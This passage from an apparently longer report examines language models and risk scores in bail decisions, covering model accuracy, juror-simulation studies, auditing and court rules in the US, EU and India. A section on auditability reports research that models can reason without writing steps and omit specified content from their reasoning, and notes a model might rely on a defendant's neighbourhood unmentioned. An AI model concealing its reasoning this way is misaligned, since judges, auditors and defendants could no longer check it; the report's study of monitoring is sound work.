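Without help, all four models were right less often than a rule that always granted bail, which would have been right in roughly 62 percent of these cases. Only 38 percent of Qwen's denials matched the court's ruling, about the same as denying bail at random. When the models wrongly denied bail, their stated confidence was high about 68 percent of the time, so a judge who saw only that confidence would usually have had no warning of the error.

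Retrieval and fine-tuning both helped, and worked best together. Even then, the Indian court had granted bail in nearly a third of the cases where the best model denied it. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, so their high error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models.

### When the defendant speaks

A formula like the PSA does not use anything the defendant says. A language model could read a transcript of the hearing, but *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) suggests that speaking could help a defendant with one model and hurt them with another. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed US criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and gave verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for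 not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

Between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was harsher after the statement, although the defendants were trying to win sympathy or justify what they had done.

| Model | More lenient after statement | Harsher after statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% |
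| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% |

Showing remorse helped defendants when DeepSeek and Gemini models judged them, but it hurt them with Grok and a few GPT models, which sometimes treated an apology as an admission of guilt in their written reasons. The models were more consistently influenced by whether the defendant's background suited the politics of the juror they were playing. Models playing conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than those playing liberal ones.

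These models were judging guilt, which a bail court does not decide, and Wu told them to act as jurors with particular views. Some of the changes may also be random, because the models ran at a low temperature that still allows some variation. But if a court used such a model, a defence lawyer's advice to apologise, or to say nothing, could become bad advice after a software update.

### Whether written reasons help an auditor

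Language models can explain every decision, but this may not make them easier to audit than a statistical model with thousands of decision trees, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the Dane County test, Llama 3 had to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation cannot have guided the decision.

Asking for the reasoning first would be better, but a model may not need to write its reasoning down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing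 any steps, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding bail from nine facts probably takes much less reasoning than those 40-minute problems, so a current model could easily reach an answer before writing any explanation.

The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This matters for bail because a model might use a defendant's neighbourhood without mentioning it. But the tests used explicit instructions, and the news report notes that the institute gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, its researchers expected monitoring to get harder as models became more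 capable, according to Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

A model's written reasons can still suggest what an auditor should test. In Wu's study, a model playing a juror wrote that the defendant's "position of privilege" made the apology less sympathetic. An auditor could then vary the defendant's wealth in a few hundred files and check whether the verdicts changed. The auditor would need to run this test even if no explanation mentioned wealth.

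The auditor can also compare the model's explanations for two copies of a file that differ only in the defendant's name. Suppose the model recommends detention under one name because of "a recent missed court date" and release under the other despite "only one missed court date". Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, and a judge would see only one of them. An auditor who sees both can tell that the missed date doesn't explain the difference, because it appears in both copies. Running each copy repeatedly would then show whether the name changed the recommendation or the model's answers vary even under the same name.

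## What the law requires of scores and models in release decisions

US courts and legislatures have mostly allowed judges to see risk scores but limited how judges may use them. Their rules cover an individual decision by a judge, reasons that the defendant can challenge, access to the method, equal treatment, and validation. The best-known ruling touches on all five, although it concerned a prison sentence, not bail.

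### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison.

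Loomis argued that the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check a secret formula, the scores described groups rather than him, and COMPAS took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including its secret formula and doubts about its treatment of minority defendants.

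These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, but later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can say the same, and nobody can rerun the hearing to check. In a separate opinion meant to clarify the rule, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A transcript will rarely show which the judge did. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

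State v. Loomis concerned only the use of risk scores at sentencing, so the ruling doesn't settle how bail judges may use them. Scores are easier to justify at bail in one respect, because a bail judge mainly has to decide how likely misconduct is. The court considered them a poor guide to the length of a sentence, which also has to punish and deter. But they are harder to justify at bail in other respects, because the defendant is presumed innocent and the defence may have only minutes to find a mistake in the score.

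### An individual decision by a judge

Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. The Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release* requires each decision to be individualised and bars judges from using a risk tool as the sole basis for detention. To detain someone, the prosecutor must in most cases prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person poses a real and present threat, based on the specific facts of the case, and that no conditions of release could reduce that threat enough.

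A score alone would be unlikely to meet that burden even without the express ban. In the PSA's development data, only 11 percent of people with the top violence score had a new violent arrest. That rate describes people with similar records and reflects almost nothing about the current case. A prosecutor could reply that an 11 percent chance of violence is still a threat. The statute gives no minimum probability, so the judge still has to decide how much risk is too much.

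The case of Hassan Travis, whom police accused of robbing a man and shooting at him, helped shape New Jersey's rules. Travis had no record, and the PSA gave him the lowest possible risk scores for missing court and new criminal activity. The state's release matrix still recommended against release because the charge was first-degree robbery. A court rule at the time let judges treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention.

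In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also covered Travis's appeal, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a recommendation against release based only on the charge could no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. In 2022, the legislature partly reversed this for certain gun crimes. A recommendation against release in those cases may now count as *prima facie* evidence, which can be enough to overcome the presumption of release unless the defence rebuts it.

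Grant's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), a directive to judges from the administrative director of New Jersey's courts, explains the change and adds that no other recommendation against release may count this way. A PSA score of 6 for missed court dates or new criminal activity still leads to a recommendation against release if the charge makes the person eligible for detention, but the prosecutor needs further evidence to keep the person in jail. New Jersey law therefore gives some gun charges more weight than any risk score.

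A "sole basis" rule restricts the judge rather than the tool, so a judge can use any kind of tool and comply by giving another reason for the decision, such as the seriousness of the charge. However, the PSA may leave more of the decision to the judge than a language model would. It leaves out the strength of the evidence and the person's family circumstances, so someone else has to weigh them. A language model given the whole file could weigh everything in it and draft the individual findings. If the judge signed that draft without reading the file, the record would show an individual decision that the judge had not actually made.

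### Reasons that can be challenged

In Illinois, a judge who detains someone must summarise the reasons in writing and explain why less restrictive conditions would not be enough. Both sides can appeal. New Jersey requires judges to explain any departure from the tool's recommendation, which gives a busy judge a small incentive to follow it.

Jonathan Mercedes' appeal shows why stated reasons matter. He faced separate sets of charges for a shooting and for possessing heroin. The trial judge released him despite two recommendations against release and put the reasons on the record, so prosecutors could challenge each one. The Supreme Court found that the judge had treated two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted the evidence because of doubts about an informant, an issue that normally comes up later. It sent the case back for a new decision.

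A points formula shows exactly how a score was calculated, such as 3 points for a pending charge, but not why the person should be in jail. COMPAS reports the answers it used and the final score, but not how the answers produced the score. A language model can write a full explanation that discusses the evidence and the alternatives to detention. Of the three, this looks most like what Illinois requires, but the model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

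That may matter less if the judge adopts the reasons as their own. An appeal court asks whether the stated reasons are lawful and fit the record, but it cannot check whether they were the judge's actual reasons. On this view, a judge could properly use a model's draft after checking every fact in it. But a judge with five minutes for each case might check very little.

### Access to the method

Northpointe treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis had enough access because he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record listed in his report, and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. But if he had found a mistake in the number of arrests, he could not have shown how much it changed his score.

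The judges had the same difficulty. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject.

A public formula makes this kind of challenge much easier. Mercedes' second PSA counted the shooting charges as pending when he allegedly committed the drug offences, and gave him scores of 5 for missed court dates and 6 for new criminal activity. The Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the charges did not count as pending. The table uses the PSA's published points to show how this correction affects his scores. It assumes that he had once served a sentence of at least 14 days, which is consistent with both reported scores.

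| Fact | FTA points | NCA points |
|---|---|---|
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Older missed court dates | 1 | – |
| Prior convictions, including one for violence | 1 | 3 |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 |
| Total without a pending charge | 4 (score of 4) | 6 (score of 4) |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 |
| Total with a pending charge | 5 (score of 5) | 9 (score of 6) |

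Removing one entry lowers his score for new criminal activity from 6 to 4. In the development data, 55 percent of people who scored 6 were rearrested, compared with 30 percent of those who scored 4. A defence lawyer could do this calculation during the hearing.

The Illinois General Assembly's statute *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release* requires the court to give defence counsel the risk assessment tool's scoring system. It also lets the defendant challenge the tool's validity and present evidence against it. California's 2019 law, *CA SB36* (LegiScan), requires pretrial agencies to publish each tool's line items, scoring and weighting. Courts and agencies would have trouble meeting these requirements if a vendor kept its formula secret.

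It is less clear what these laws would require of a language model. Some developers publish all the numbers a model learned in training, but a lawyer can't tell from billions of numbers how much a missed court date counts. Giving the defence the same model, prompt and settings would be more useful, because the lawyer could correct a mistake in the file, run the request again and see how the answer changed. Loomis had no way to do this. The lawyer would need several runs if the answers varied. No court appears to have decided whether giving the defence this access would count as disclosing a "scoring system".

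### Equal treatment

Loomis objected to any use of sex in his scores. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. The state said the tool compared each person with others of the same sex, and Loomis suspected it treated being male as a risk factor. The court decided the difference did not matter, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both.

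That reasoning might fail under a different legal challenge. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics on young men's drinking, but the court held that loose generalisations about a group could not justify unequal treatment under the Equal Protection Clause. Loomis cited the case but brought no equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not rule on one.

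Several states address discrimination in their pretrial laws. New Jersey's tool must not discriminate by race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status, according to The Fund for New Jersey's *Criminal Justice Reform*. The Illinois legislature told the state's Supreme Court to consider a tool that does not discriminate by race, gender, schooling, neighbourhood or socio-economic status, according to FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*.

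Neither provision specifies how to measure discrimination, and the measures conflict when base rates differ. If discriminating by gender means using gender as an input, the PSA passes and a tool with separate scales for men and women fails. If it means that the same score indicates different risks for men and women, a tool can fail because it leaves gender out. This happened in New York City, where women with low scores attended court less often than men with the same scores.

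Illinois's longer list would be a problem for the federal PTRA, which scores education and employment. The PSA uses neither, although poverty can still affect a person's criminal record. A language model that reads a police report will usually see the street where the arrest took place. Telling the model to ignore neighbourhoods does not prove that it does, so the court would need a counterfactual test to check.

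California's law requires agencies to measure and publish any disparate effect or bias based on gender, race or ethnicity, but the provision sets no limit on how large the gap may be. The same part of the penal code led to the Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), a report to the legislature with recommendations for reducing bias.

### Validation

Wisconsin's prison and probation department chose COMPAS in 2012. Four years later, nobody had completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending in the state. The Loomis court let judges keep using the score but required a warning that no Wisconsin study had been completed.

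Pretrial laws are stricter. Illinois allows only tools that are "regularly validated." California required agencies to validate their tools by 2021 and at least every three years after that, using their own most recent data or, if they had none, data from a similar part of the state.

Illinois defines a risk tool as an empirically validated instrument that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court dates or prevents future crime. Read literally, this definition requires a tool to reduce missed court dates or crime, not just predict them accurately. The Dane County trial found no such effect for the PSA. A court would probably read the definition more loosely, because otherwise few existing tools would qualify.

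A language model could in principle meet a validation requirement the same way as the PSA, by scoring past cases that were not in its training data. A points formula can stay the same for years, so a study of 2024 cases still describes the tool that a judge uses in 2026. But a company may replace its language model within months, so a court would have to keep using the exact version and prompt it had tested for the results to remain valid. This is easier with a model that the court can download than with one that a company runs and updates.

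### California from SB 10 to SB 574

In 2018, California's legislature passed SB 10, which would have ended cash bail and made risk tools central to deciding who went free. An expert panel would have decided which scores counted as low, medium and high risk, according to LegalFix's *CA Penal Code § 1320.25* (2019). The bail industry gathered enough signatures to put the law to a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected it.

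The vote kept cash bail but did not ban risk tools. People could have voted no because they distrusted the tools or because they wanted to keep money bail, and the ballot did not separate the two. Counties continued to use the tools. The Judicial Council of California (2024) listed eight counties using the PSA, seven using a tool developed in Ohio, and others using versions of one from Virginia. The disclosure and validation duties, which the legislature passed separately in 2019, still apply in all of these counties.

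Since September 2025, any California court that lets its judges or staff use generative AI must have a policy on its use, with a first deadline of 15 December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025). A separate guideline, Standard 10.80, covers judges' own work on cases. The ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports that the guideline suggests judges consider disclosing their use of AI in content for the public.

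SB 574 became law on 30 September 2026. It bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, and arbitrators from delegating any part of their decisions to it. It places no such ban on judges, though an earlier version would have made them disclose any reliance on generative AI in civil and criminal rulings. Legislators removed that requirement, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. The final law only directs the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80 and make any necessary changes.

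An arbitrator in a contract dispute now has a stricter statutory rule on AI than a judge who decides whether someone goes to jail. This is strange, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) lists careless reliance on AI by judges, as well as lawyers, among the reasons for concern. Judges' general duties still apply, and the council could write a stricter standard.

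### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI to predict crime and regulates others. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their behavior. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

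The word "solely" means that the Act permits other tools, which it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems that police and other law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of offending, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling. Another covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A language model that read bail files and recommended decisions would fall into the second category. Developers must document and test high-risk systems and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

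As adopted, the Act applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for these categories to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A court would therefore need to check the amended text before assuming that the duties already bind it.

The Act may not cover a formula like the PSA. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Staff could score the PSA by hand, although its designers used statistics to choose the points. If the PSA did count as AI, its score for missed court dates would probably still fall outside the Article 5 ban, which concerns criminal offences. A language model would clearly count as AI, whatever it predicted.

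### India

In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT about the law on bail in cases where an assault involved cruelty. He quoted the answer in an order refusing bail, but wrote that the answer was only meant to give a broader picture of bail law and was not a view on the merits. ChatGPT did not have the case file or predict what the accused would do, so the judge's use of it was more like consulting an unreliable textbook than using a risk score.

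Court rules have since become stricter. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy that bars the state's district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must check the results and the courts must record each use.

Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports that former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud proposed five tests for AI in court at a conference in November 2026. Under his proposal, judges must keep control of decisions, and no AI probability score may be used in matters of personal liberty. Courts must also tell people when AI is used in their case, make sure the technology reaches those without digital access, and keep court data secure. He proposed that courts not use a tool that fails any of these tests.

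The ban on probability scores is the test that matters most for bail, but a language model might get around it by writing, without any numbers, that the accused "has repeatedly ignored court dates and has few ties to the area". A judge would understand this as a prediction. It would also be harder to test than a stated 40 percent, because it gives no rate to compare with how often such people miss court.

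### Judges predict too

Defenders of risk tools reply that bail judges predict conduct with or without a score. A judge who calls someone a flight risk has estimated a probability without stating it. The Loomis court shared this concern, noting that decisions about treatment and supervision had often been based on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice rather than tested facts. It saw risk tools as a way to give judges better information.

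A judge deciding without a score would do badly on several of the requirements above. Nobody validates judges' predictions every three years or publishes the weight they give to a missed court date, and nobody has to measure how their errors differ by race. When researchers have measured judges' errors, many judges have predicted worse than an algorithm. On this argument, if scores were banned, judges would still make predictions, but defendants would lose the only ones they can check.

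A judge is responsible for the decision in a way that a tool cannot be. The defendant can speak to the judge and perhaps change the judge's mind, a higher court can overrule the decision, and in many states voters can remove the judge. A judge's bad habits also affect only one courtroom, while a flaw in a statewide tool affects every case. This second difference matters less, because a flaw that appears in every case is also easier to find and correct.

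The comparison with judges is a good argument for showing them a published formula, which is easier to check than a judge's intuition and leaves the judge responsible for the decision. It is a weaker argument for COMPAS, because a defendant who cannot see the formula has only exchanged one hidden prediction for another. Much the same is true of a language model whose version nobody has fixed or tested, and the model's ability to write convincing reasons could make the judge less likely to question it.
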